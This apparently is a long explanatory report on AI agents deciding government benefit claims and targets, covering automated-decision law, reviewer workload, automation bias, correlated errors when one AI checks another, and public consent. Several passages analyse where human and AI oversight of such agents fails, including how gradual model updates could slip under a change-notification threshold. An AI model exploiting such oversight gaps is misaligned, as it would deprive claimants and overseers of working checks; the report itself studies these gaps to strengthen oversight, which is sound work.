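European law is more explicit about decisions made without a person. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and national laws that provide suitable safeguards. Having a person sign off on a decision may not be enough to take it outside Article 22. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score produced by a company was itself an automated decision if a lender relied on it heavily. China's 2021 privacy law contains a similar right.

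The exception for national laws leaves countries free to make very different choices:

- **Germany** has allowed fully automated administrative decisions since 2017, but under the general rule a law must authorize them and the official must have no discretion or room for judgment. Software could therefore calculate a payment but not decide whether to forgive a debt out of compassion. A separate rule for social benefits allows automation unless something about the case calls for an official.
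- **France** has a constitutional limit. In 2018 its Constitutional Council ruled that a public body cannot base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval. The body must also be able to explain in detail how the system reached its result.
- **Sweden** is more permissive. Its general law on public administration, in force since 2018, lists automation as one of the ordinary ways for a national agency to make a decision, without excluding those that involve discretion. People still have rights to reasons and to appeal.
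- **Britain** replaced its version of Article 22 in 2025. Organizations may now generally make significant decisions by software if they inform people and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, including the health records in a disability claim.

The French ruling is probably the hardest for a language model to satisfy. An AI claims agent could meet the requirement that a system not revise its own rules if its model changes only when the agency installs a new version. But nobody can yet explain in detail how a large model reaches a particular answer.

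The EU's AI Act will require makers of systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits, to manage risks, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and by the following July an amendment had moved the date to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Postponing the duties therefore took about eight months, even with 27 countries and an elected parliament involved.

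Canada's 2019 directive on automated decisions imposes stricter obligations as the stakes rise, and it requires a person to make the final decision when the effects are most serious. ACUS (2024), a US government body that studies administrative procedure, recommended this sliding scale as a useful model.

### The capability-accountability trap

Laws of this kind pile up partly because modern government is hard to understand. Caputo argues that governments have faced a "capability-accountability trap" since the United States began regulating railroads in 1887. New technology creates problems that only experts can handle, so legislatures give power to expert agencies. Judges, politicians and the public cannot tell whether the experts are right, so they demand records, reasons and hearings, which are easier to check than the decisions themselves. Each demand makes sense, but together they make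 government slower and harder to understand.

In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency lowered the annual limit on fine particles in the air from 12 micrograms per cubic meter to 9. Changing that one number took three years and drew 700,000 public comments. The agency's explanation was about 200 pages long, although the law requires only a "concise general statement".

AI could help a lot with the comments. If a person spent five minutes on each, reading them would take about 58,000 hours, or 29 people working for a year. Many comments on such rules are form letters, which software can group so that the agency answers each argument once. But the agency announced in June 2021 that it would reconsider the limit and did not open its proposal to comment until January 2023, so more than half the time had passed before there were any comments to read. Caputo also blames fear of lawsuits for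 much of the length of such documents, and an agency that drafts faster might write a longer defense.

He reads the Supreme Court's recent decisions as an attempt to make government simple enough to oversee. Several of them limit what an agency could do with AI agents:

| Decision | What the Court held | Consequence for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | Agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of major economic or political importance | An agency cannot gain such a power by becoming better at using it |
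| *Loper Bright* (2024) | Judges decide for themselves what an unclear statute means | An agent's reading of the law gets no special weight |
| *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) | Someone accused of securities fraud has a right to a jury before paying a civil penalty | An agent cannot replace the jury |
| *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) | The president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will | A president has more power to make commissions adopt AI, or drop it |

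*Slaughter* overruled a 1935 decision that had protected such commissions. Dozens of agencies have similar protections, which are now legally vulnerable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On the same day, the Court upheld protections for the governors of the Federal Reserve. It did not settle whether the judges who hear claims inside agencies can keep theirs. If they cannot, a president might be able to remove a judge who overturned too many of an AI agent's denials.

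Caputo agrees with the Court that officials have become hard to hold to account, but thinks the Court's solution leaves government less able to deal with complex problems. He wants to use AI to help outsiders understand government, for example by letting congressional staff ask questions in plain English about the records behind a rule. Congress gave power to agencies because it would otherwise have had to rebuild itself to do their work, and *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) argues that administrative law's experience with that choice can guide delegation to AI.

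He expects AI to make routine decisions under fixed criteria, such as those on benefit claims, more accurate and better explained. For choices about values, such as how much economic cost to accept for cleaner air, he would have AI set out the options and democratic institutions decide. Disability claims do not fit neatly into the routine group, because deciding whether someone in pain could manage a desk job takes judgment.

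### Caputo's three proposals

His first proposal is a model and system dossier, a file on each AI system that an agency relies on to make rules or decide individual cases. It would cover the system's data, test results, known weaknesses, changes and responsible officials, and whether a person reviews every output. The dossier would be part of the official record, so a claimant could ask a court to overturn a decision because the testing was inadequate.

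The strongest objection to Caputo's proposal is that it adds another layer of paperwork, when his own article is about the harm paperwork does. Agencies already fail to complete the documents that the White House requires for most of their high-impact systems. Caputo accepts that the proposal fails if the cost of audits rises in step with the complexity of the systems, but he answers that one audit can serve many decisions. If a dossier took 3,000 hours and the disability agency decided 120,000 claims a year, it would add a minute and a half per claim, far less than the two hours an examiner needs. But an air-quality rule, Caputo's main example, is a single decision and would require the full 3,000 hours, so the dossier suits benefit claims much better.

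Second, a **material-model-change trigger** would require an agency to update the dossier, notify the public and explain the expected effects whenever a new version of a system significantly changed its results, its reasoning or the groups it affects. Caputo argues that such a change can amount to rewriting the rule the system applies. The White House memo similarly calls for a new assessment after a "significant modification", but the assessment is internal and the memo creates no public comment process.

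Such a trigger could delay improvements. If a better model stopped denying people with a rare disease, the change in results would require the agency to go through the process before it could help them. Letting changes that only help claimants take effect at once, with notice afterwards, could reduce this delay. An agency could also avoid the trigger by making changes in small steps. Suppose the threshold is a two-point change in the share of claims denied, and four updates each raise that share by 1.5 points. No single update would meet the threshold, but together they would add 7,200 denials a year. Comparing each version with the last one announced to the public would prevent this.

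Under the third proposal, **deference to audit**, courts would presume that the technical part of a decision was reasonable if the agency had tested, documented and monitored its system and an independent auditor had confirmed that it had done so. Judges would not have to understand the model, and agencies would have a reason to pay for good tests. The auditors could include GAO, inspectors general and, for the riskiest systems, a central office.

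But an audit of the whole system doesn't show whether one claimant's decision was right. An agent that is right 98% of the time would do very well in an audit and still give 2,400 of the agency's 120,000 claimants a wrong decision each year. Caputo would let them challenge specific flaws, but a sick person without a lawyer is unlikely to find a flaw that the auditors missed. It is also hard to say which part of a decision is technical when an agent writes all of it. The presumption would be safer if it applied only to challenges against the system as a whole, and a claimant who disputed her own denial got a fresh review of her evidence.

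Congress would have to enact Caputo's proposals, or courts could develop some of them case by case. Judges who recently stopped deferring to agencies' expertise may hesitate to defer to auditors, although Caputo argues that a completed audit is easier to verify than a claim of superior expertise.

### Which limits could change

Officials often treat the law as a fixed obstacle, but much of it is easier to change than it looks. The limits on the disability agency come from several sources:

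| Limit | Source | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Only an appointed officer may hold significant authority | Constitution | The Supreme Court, or a constitutional amendment |
| Claimants get notice and a chance to be heard | Constitution, with details in statutes | The Supreme Court or an amendment, and Congress for the details |
| Only officers and employees may receive the power to decide Social Security claims | Statute | Congress |
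| A contracting officer must be an individual with a written appointment | Statute and regulation | Congress, and the executive for the details |
| High-impact AI needs minimum safeguards | White House memo | The White House |
| A second lawyer reads every denial | Habit | A manager |

The same limit on automating official decisions can have a different legal source in another country. German legislators could use an ordinary law to repeal their restriction on automating discretionary decisions, while French legislators would have to satisfy the Constitutional Council.

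Executive rules are the easiest to change. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo on buying language models, expires after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The content of such rules can still outlast the president who made them. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the safeguards in the Biden and Trump memos to the same decade of work by civil society, industry and academia. Agencies had already begun to build their procedures around the Biden version, which may have made it easier to keep much of it than to start again.

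Statutes are harder to change, whether to permit automation or to restrict it. Congress could copy the British sentence about computers, but it would need a majority in both houses and the president's signature. It could also require a named official to approve every denial. Such a law would probably survive *Slaughter*, since the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules of procedure for agencies. But a president who wanted faster automation could veto the bill.

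A legal limit also matters only if someone can enforce it. Claimants can appeal when an agent wrongly denies their claims, but they have no reason to appeal an approval, and taxpayers who object to the approval can seldom sue. An agency could therefore automate approvals with little risk of a lawsuit, even if the statute did not clearly allow it, which would leave auditors and Congress as the main checks.

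The constitutional limits are the hardest to remove, but they still allow a great deal of automation. Agents could collect the evidence, calculate payments and draft every decision, and with a new statute they could probably make many first decisions too. Appointed judges would still have to hold the hearings. Suppose that agents deny 4,000 claims a month, a quarter of those claimants appeal, and a judge can hear 40 cases a month. The agency then needs 25 judges however quickly its agents work, and 50 if claims double and the rates of denial and appeal stay the same.

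## Whether human reviewers can keep up

Requiring a person to approve every decision protects claimants from an AI agent's mistakes, but the agency then can't decide cases faster than its staff can check them. Suppose AI agents at a large benefits agency make 10,000 decisions a day, including small ones such as recalculating a payment. If a reviewer spends six minutes on each, the reviews take 1,000 hours a day, which would occupy 125 people full time. At 20 seconds each, they take about 56 hours and seven people, but 20 seconds is only long enough to read about 80 words.

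Six minutes is realistic for a narrow check. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) reports that experienced caseworkers timed by one state took under five minutes to check only the income in a food-benefit case, and about seven and a half for a broader review. If the agents' output grew to 50,000 decisions a day, the agency would need 625 reviewers at six minutes per decision. The original 125 reviewers would have only 72 seconds for each one.

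AI can also speed up the reviewing. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check whether a creditor has met the requirements to win a case that the debtor has not contested. It raised their accuracy by 6% and cut their time by over 25%. The same saving would reduce the 125 reviewers to about 94, still far more than seven.

### What reviewers do with AI advice

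Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. A reviewer may accept a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the system raised no alert. The Los Angeles caseworkers made the first kind of mistake when they did far worse on easy questions after seeing a chatbot's wrong suggestions.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%.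 In the trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot show that, because the cadets were better at the task from the start and took the survey three years after the public did. Cadets also switched almost twice as often when the experimenters described the source of the advice as extensively tested. The advice was right or wrong at random, so that description was no help in judging it. In a real office, a careless test could mislead conscientious reviewers in the same way.

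The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is hard to interpret because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice.

Better AI can make reviewing harder. Kahn and her coauthors cite a 2016 research review that found people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate. If the benefits agents get 2% of decisions wrong, each of the 125 reviewers will see fewer than two errors among the 80 decisions they check each day. If the agents get one in a thousand wrong, a reviewer will see an error about once every two and a half weeks.

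Experienced staff may resist automation bias better than the laboratory results imply. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to be careful. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, cites studies reporting that judges often override AI recommendations. But overriding an algorithm does not necessarily improve the decision. In a 2019 experiment that the review describes, people with algorithmic advice made more accurate predictions than people without it, but less accurate ones than the algorithm alone.

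Governments have come to depend on human review. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes it as quickly becoming the default safeguard in US policy. Green (2021) objected that rules requiring human review let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm their algorithms do. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

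*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report from two advocacy organizations, concludes that existing research does not establish which kinds of human oversight suit benefits work. It recommends giving reviewers the training, time and support to overturn the system's decisions. Involving staff was not enough to prevent wrong accusations in Michigan's fraud detection system.

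### Human review in war

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003, a standard example of people trusting a machine too much, had several causes. The UK inquiry into the loss of a British Tornado jet found that the battery's software had classified the plane as an incoming missile and that the crew had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. It also found that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. More skeptical operators might have held their fire, but they would still have lacked the signal that normally marks a friendly aircraft.

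Reviewers can also cause deaths by distrusting a system that is right. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and her coauthors, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Accounts differ on how carefully Israeli officers reviewed targets marked by Lavender, an AI system that helped identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, reported that intelligence officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military replied that its analysts examine targets independently. Kahn and colleagues consider the reports of reviews lasting seconds likely incorrect, citing later reporting by the Washington Post. They attribute how Israel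 used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders accepted. If that is right, more time per target would have changed little, because careful reviewers would still have applied their commanders' threshold.

With Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, according to a study that Kahn and her coauthors cite. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. If each check took six minutes, it would take 63 people working full time to check the 5,000 targets a day that one official described to Steckler.

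On February 28, the first day of that war, missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, reports that at least 157 people died, most of them children. By June the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians, and had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit.

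*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that in September Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, who said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike. Despite the headline, AI was one of four causes in Bloomberg's account. A French summary, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, identifies the AI system as Maven, which Palantir supplies.

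Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault in the strike (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude was reportedly part of the system at the time. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web).

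Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by November 26. Until it does, outsiders cannot check whether Maven proposed the school as a target or how long anyone spent reviewing it. If the reviewers had only the outdated images, more time might not have revealed the mistake. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software could flag old images across a long target list, but someone would still have to get new ones.

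### The "untenable" remark

Staff cuts have made human review harder for civilian agencies too. The Agriculture Department lost 21% of its workforce in 2025, according to *Under Trump, the Department of Agriculture Has Ditched Conservation and Climate Efforts* (Gustin and Aldhous, 2026). If the benefits agency lost the same share of its 125 reviewers, those remaining would have less than five minutes for each decision, down from six.

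In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources. He wanted agents to do the work and report back. Will reports that Rojas would let agents run unattended only with minimal access, and only where the agency had analyzed its networks and monitored them continuously. These safeguards address network security and would not catch errors such as an agent misreading a doctor's letter.

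Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, defended keeping a human in the loop at the same event. He compared using AI to giving a gun to a child, and said that "you are still responsible for the consequences." His argument does not address the staff shortage that Rojas had described. An agency that requires human review but has too few reviewers will be able to hold someone responsible for each mistake, but it may not prevent many mistakes.

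Rojas's approach resembles what specialists call a human on the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses this term for a person who monitors a system and intervenes in exceptions, and "human over the loop" for one who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Both arrangements need fewer people, but decisions can take effect before anyone reviews them.

### Checking fewer decisions

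The table compares ways for the benefits agency to check its 10,000 daily decisions, assuming that the agents get 2% of them, or 200, wrong. An ordinary check takes six minutes and an audit takes two hours. The second AI is right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first AI's.

| Method | Decisions people check each day | Full-time reviewers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
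| Check everything | 10,000 | 125 | Errors that reviewers accept |
| Random sample of 2% | 200 | 2.5 | About 98% of individual errors |
| Riskiest 10% | 1,000 | 12.5 | Errors in cases that look safe |
| Later audit of 50 decisions | 50 | 12.5 | Harm done before the audit |
| Second AI, with people settling disagreements | 680 | 8.5 | Errors that both systems make |

Reviewing a random sample is the least laborious way to learn how often the agents make mistakes. A month of sampling would estimate the 2% error rate to within about half a percentage point. But sampling is a poor way to find rare problems. If the agents wrongly denied one person a day for an unusual reason, it would take 50 working days on average for such a case to appear in the sample.

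Reviewing risky cases finds more errors per hour, and AI can raise that rate further. Chohlas-Wood simulated such reviews with federal data on food benefits, because from October 2027 states with payment error rates of 6% or more must pay part of the cost of benefits. In one version, a statistical model ranked cases by risk, and reviewers spent ten minutes on each part of a file they checked, with a 50% chance of fixing any errors there. In another, a language model flagged discrepancies, such as a wage that did not match a pay stub. Checking a flag took five minutes and corrected 80% of real errors.

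Of 27 jurisdictions with high error rates, 25 got below 6% with risk scores alone, 19 with AI flags alone and 26 with both. Where risk scores alone and the combination both met that threshold, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much. AI flags alone were not enough in Massachusetts, since a model cannot detect a job that the applicant never mentioned. These results depend on assumptions about an AI tool that remains largely unproven. When Chohlas-Wood varied the kinds of errors the tool could detect, the number of jurisdictions that got below 6% with flags alone ranged from 14 to 27.

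An agency could also have people review only the decisions with low confidence scores, but the scores can be unreliable. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight versions of the instructions and settings. Accuracy, measured against human coders, was between 68.2% and 70.3% for all eight, but the same confidence threshold would have sent anywhere from 0.9% to 41% of the outputs to a person, depending on the version. The benefits agency would need about one reviewer at the low end of that range and 51 at the high end.

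Yorke's results also show a weakness of AI reviewers. On 191 questions, about one in six, all eight versions gave the same answer, which differed from the human coders'. Reviewing only the questions where the versions disagreed would have missed all of these. Using a different company's model should help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors. But it also found that accurate models share more errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. In the table's example, a second AI with unrelated mistakes would overlook about ten of the 200 wrong decisions. If it shared half of the first AI's mistakes, it would overlook at least 100.

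Audits can find information that is missing from the file a reviewer sees. State auditors who check food benefits interview recipients again and collect new information, so they may discover the unreported job. By then the agency has already paid the benefits, and someone it wrongly denied may have gone months without them. Audits therefore suit mistakes that an agency can easily reverse. Where the law lets software approve claims, an agency could have people review every denial and only a sample of the approvals. If 2,000 of the 10,000 decisions were denials and it sampled 2% of the rest, it would need about 27 reviewers.

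Who does the checking also matters. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner interviewed six German officials from federal, state and municipal agencies. Separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility generally approved a project at set points, such as when it began to use new data, and seldom supervised it afterwards. These units often had adversarial relations with project teams, and some teams cut back their plans before asking for approval.

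Separate units could still test agents before launch and audit them occasionally, but Schmitz and colleagues argue that agents act too often for such units to oversee their daily work. They would give that job to the departments that use the agents, with some central oversight because working with AI may influence the staff's judgment. Six interviews in one country are limited evidence, and they did not test whether their proposal catches more errors. The officials also described staff outside the digital units as short of technical skills and already overloaded, so a claims office would have to set aside some of the hours that agents save for its examiners to oversee them.

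## Public trust and political consent

Even if the law lets AI agents decide claims and reviewers can keep up with them, people may refuse to accept the result. Trust is the expectation of good results, such as a claimant's belief that an agent will calculate her payment correctly. Legitimacy is people's acceptance that someone has the right to decide. The same claimant might trust the arithmetic and still think that only a person should be able to deny her claim. Consent here means that those who could block a decision choose not to. An unpopular system can have consent if the people who dislike it lack the power to block it, and a congressional committee can withhold consent from a popular system by refusing to fund it.

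Polls about particular decisions are more useful than the general questions about AI that most polls ask. In October 2026, 64% of US adults told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast, but someone who believes that may still welcome software that renews a passport in a day. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 27% of Americans use AI every day, yet fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision without human supervision on parole, hiring, loans, college admission or priority for a medical procedure. Between 45% and 54% want no AI in those decisions. In a September survey by AP-NORC (2026), 46% expected AI to make complicated information easier to understand, but only 22% expected it to help people tell whether information about the government is true.

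### Decisions by people, by AI and by both

Experiments are more informative than polls because researchers can describe the same decision to different people and vary who makes it. The clearest pattern is that people object much more to AI that decides alone than to AI that helps a person decide. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), 264 people rated the fairness of a legal decision online. They gave lower ratings when told that an AI judge had made it, but about the same ratings for a human judge as for a human working with AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews a 2020 German experiment in which participants consistently saw government decisions made by AI alone as illegitimate.

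People's objections can be very small when an AI system proposes and officials decide. *With AI through the energy crisis* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2022 in which 1,205 Germans read a description of how officials choose sites for wind turbines. Either a citizens' council or an AI system proposed the sites, and a regional authority made the final decision in both versions. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the AI version 0.23 points lower for how much say citizens had. The study detected no difference in how fair they thought the process was or how good they thought the result was. The gap might be even smaller in practice, because few planning offices consult a citizens' council.

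For an agency short of reviewers, the public's main condition, that a person be involved, is the hardest to meet. Such an agency may be tempted to use nominal reviewers. The participants read that a person was involved, but they could not see whether that person would spend six minutes on a file or 20 seconds. A nominal reviewer might therefore reassure the public as well as a careful one, at least until a scandal.

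Officials may also overestimate how much safeguards reassure people. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) compared how 842 senior Finnish administrators and 3,245 citizens judged decisions about child protection. Openness about the algorithm and room for human discretion made the decisions seem more legitimate to both groups, but the effect was larger among the administrators.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) studied how people respond to hearing about the drawbacks of AI. They showed 1,198 people in Britain short descriptions of tax administration, welfare applications and bail decisions. Some described people doing the work, as they do now, while others described AI doing it and explained the benefits. The descriptions of AI and its benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but they also increased people's sense of losing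 control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale.

Other descriptions gave the same benefits and added one of three risks: that the government would come to depend on AI, that people could not properly challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them. Among people who read these, trust fell below its level for human administration, the feeling of losing control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4, and roughly two thirds or more wanted the state to use less AI.

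Wuttke and his coauthors call the danger "failure by success". Early gains win support and AI spreads, but people then discover the drawbacks, as Australians did with Robodebt, and withdraw their trust. Their experiment did not follow anyone over time, so it cannot show that this sequence will happen. It also compared AI and human decisions unevenly, because some readers got a warning about AI while the human version only described current practice. People may also start to question human decisions once AI is a conceivable alternative, according to the lead researcher of a study of discrimination in public hiring, quoted in the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*.

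A better model may do little by itself to win public acceptance. *Algorithms in the public sector*, by Wenzelburger, König and colleagues, found that acceptance depended strongly on how important people considered the problem and how much they trusted the organization using the algorithm, and much less on how well the algorithm performed. In a Dutch experiment with 2,483 people, *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* found that participants held public bodies as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. Participants held public bodies less responsible when an outside firm had built the algorithm, which gives agencies an unfortunate reason to buy such systems instead of building them.

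### Claimants and everyone else

General approval can hide the views of those with the most at stake. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In two of their three studies, participants chose between a public servant and an AI program that was faster but wrongly rejected more claims. On average, Americans accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrong rejections for a decision one week sooner, and Britons accepted five points more. If the disability agency applied the American rate to its 10,000 monthly claims, it would wrongly reject about 240 more people a month in order to decide the other claims a week sooner.

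Benefit claimants were slightly less willing to make this trade. On a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI), their answers averaged 5.9 points lower than non-claimants' in the United States and 5.7 points lower in Britain. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points in the United States and by 4.2 points in Britain, where the researchers paid for accurate guesses. British claimants predicted non-claimants' answers almost exactly.

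Telling British participants that people could appeal a wrong rejection made no significant difference to their choices. Even when the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as a public servant, they slightly preferred the public servant. The more they disliked a particular trade-off, the more they expected to lose trust in a government that made it.

### How rules harden on the way down

Opinion affects a project only through people who can stop it, and many of them work inside the government. Jennifer Pahlka, who founded the nonprofit Code for America and helped set up the US Digital Service, a team of technologists in the White House, argues in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024) that sensible rules become barriers as they pass down a hierarchy. Congress sets a flexible requirement. The department writes slightly more specific guidance, and the agency, bureau and division below it each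 write a stricter version than the last. The compliance officer at the bottom will be blamed for a failure but not for a delay.

Her main example is the Federal Information Security Management Act. The law lists about 300 security controls, and a competent team should pick the ones that suit its software. By her account, teams routinely have to implement all 300, which adds months or even years and takes time away from testing. A shorter list needs approval from every layer of management, and a single refusal means the team must implement all 300.

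In 2024 Pahlka feared that the Biden administration's safeguards for AI would harden in the same way. One health official had already told researchers that programs sending data to the agency could not use "algorithms", which would have ruled out basic statistics. She also worried about required public consultation, because federal rulemaking with public comment takes four years on average. At a four-month doubling time, an agency that waited that long would be 12 doublings behind.

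Her fear has only partly come true. Most high-impact AI uses that agencies had in operation in 2025 lacked some of the required risk paperwork, so the safeguards did not stop them. Her explanation may fit security approvals better than the rules on AI, possibly because a security officer can keep software off the network, while nobody has similar power to block an AI tool over an unfinished risk report.

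### The 7,119 pages

When unemployment claims overwhelmed the states during the pandemic, legislators summoned their labor commissioners and yelled at them about the backlog. Pahlka told Fortune (2025) that New Jersey's commissioner, Rob Asaro-Angelo, brought boxes holding the 7,119 pages of rules that governed his program and kept pointing at them.

At three minutes a page, a person would need 356 hours, or about nine working weeks, to read those rules once. An AI agent could read them in an afternoon, list the contradictions and draft a shorter version. In ChinaTalk's *State Capacity for the AI Era*, Pahlka calls this a real opportunity, because nobody had been able to show politicians what a simpler program would look like, so nobody had tested whether they would vote for it. She adds that AI "can rewrite the law, but it cannot get that law passed."

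Her reason is that some people benefit from bad rules. Some companies depend on the complexity for their business. Some rules are difficult on purpose, and she includes work requirements for Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, among them. Legislators may also have agreed on a program's procedures because they could not agree on its goal. One may want a health program to keep people out of emergency rooms, while another may want it to hold down costs. They would have to settle that disagreement before they could shorten the rules.

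Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Pahlka, guessed that a government could fix about 80% of such problems before it reached real ideological disagreement. Pahlka thought he might be right but warned that interests defend some rules even within the 80%. Other rules have no defender and survive because nobody checks them. In UX Magazine's *Friction is the feature*, Pahlka was asked why the IRS still uses fax machines. She suspected a memo or regulation from the 1980s and doubted that any law required them. If it is a memo, an AI agent could find it and a manager could cancel it the same day.

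Bain and Tsang (2024) describe a Stanford project to search federal and San Francisco laws with a language model, and warn that simplification could overlook decades of legal nuance. In 2025 San Francisco's city attorney used a Stanford tool to find the reports that city law requires departments to write, and proposed dropping or changing more than a third of roughly 500. This was an easy case because few people will object to losing a report that nobody reads, but the elected Board of Supervisors still had to vote on it.

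### Who can block a change

Legislators can refuse money or forbid a change, as Congress did when it repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drone. They can also act in advance, as New York did with a law signed in December 2024 that protects state workers from having their hours or duties cut because of AI. Pahlka understands the motive but thinks the law could leave the state's services far behind private ones.

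Unions can lobby for such laws, and they can sue. In 2025, unions representing public employees and teachers, together with a retirees' group, challenged DOGE's access to Social Security records, the kind of data claims agents would need. A federal judge restricted the access on March 20, but the Supreme Court lifted the restriction 11 weeks later, on June 6. A ruling that DOGE had unlawfully used ChatGPT to pick humanities grants for cancellation had a more lasting effect.

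Companies that profit from the existing arrangement can also resist change. Tax-software companies lobbied against Direct File, a free filing tool the IRS built, and the agency dropped it for the 2026 season. It is hard to tell how much the lobbying mattered, because many Republicans objected on principle to the IRS preparing the returns it audits. But Pahlka says some of the loudest advocates of faster defense purchasing are newer companies that want the business. She expects them to start protecting their own position eventually.

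Voters have the final say in theory, but clear cases of them stopping a government's use of AI are hard to find. The Dutch cabinet resigned over its benefits scandal in January 2021, and the prime minister's party came first again in the election two months later. Pahlka thinks programs take so long to carry out that voters are reacting to decisions made two administrations earlier. She also cites the political scientist Joe Soss, who found in the 1990s that taking part in benefit programs for the poor made people less likely to vote. The claimants who object most to AI may therefore have the least influence on elections. Organized critics can partly make up for this. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) reports that Amsterdam suspended Smart Check, an AI system that looked for welfare fraud, in 2025 after advocacy groups, lawyers and researchers criticized it. The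 system had disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents.

Several vetoes are much harder to get past than one. If the disability agency's plan needs the agreement of five bodies, and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Faster analysis would not change that figure, but a better proposal that raised each body's chance to 95% would raise it to 77%.

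### Good service, crises and compromise

Serving people well is one way to improve those odds. In a survey after the 2024 pilot, 86% of the Direct File users who responded said the service had increased their trust in the IRS. They had chosen to use Direct File, so the figure probably overstates its effect on trust, but it is consistent with the British experiment, in which reading about AI's benefits raised trust. Pahlka contrasts Direct File with the Education Department, which in the same period lost track of 70,000 emails containing proof of income from parents of student aid applicants. Direct File was ended despite the trust it had built, since its satisfied users were not the people deciding its future.

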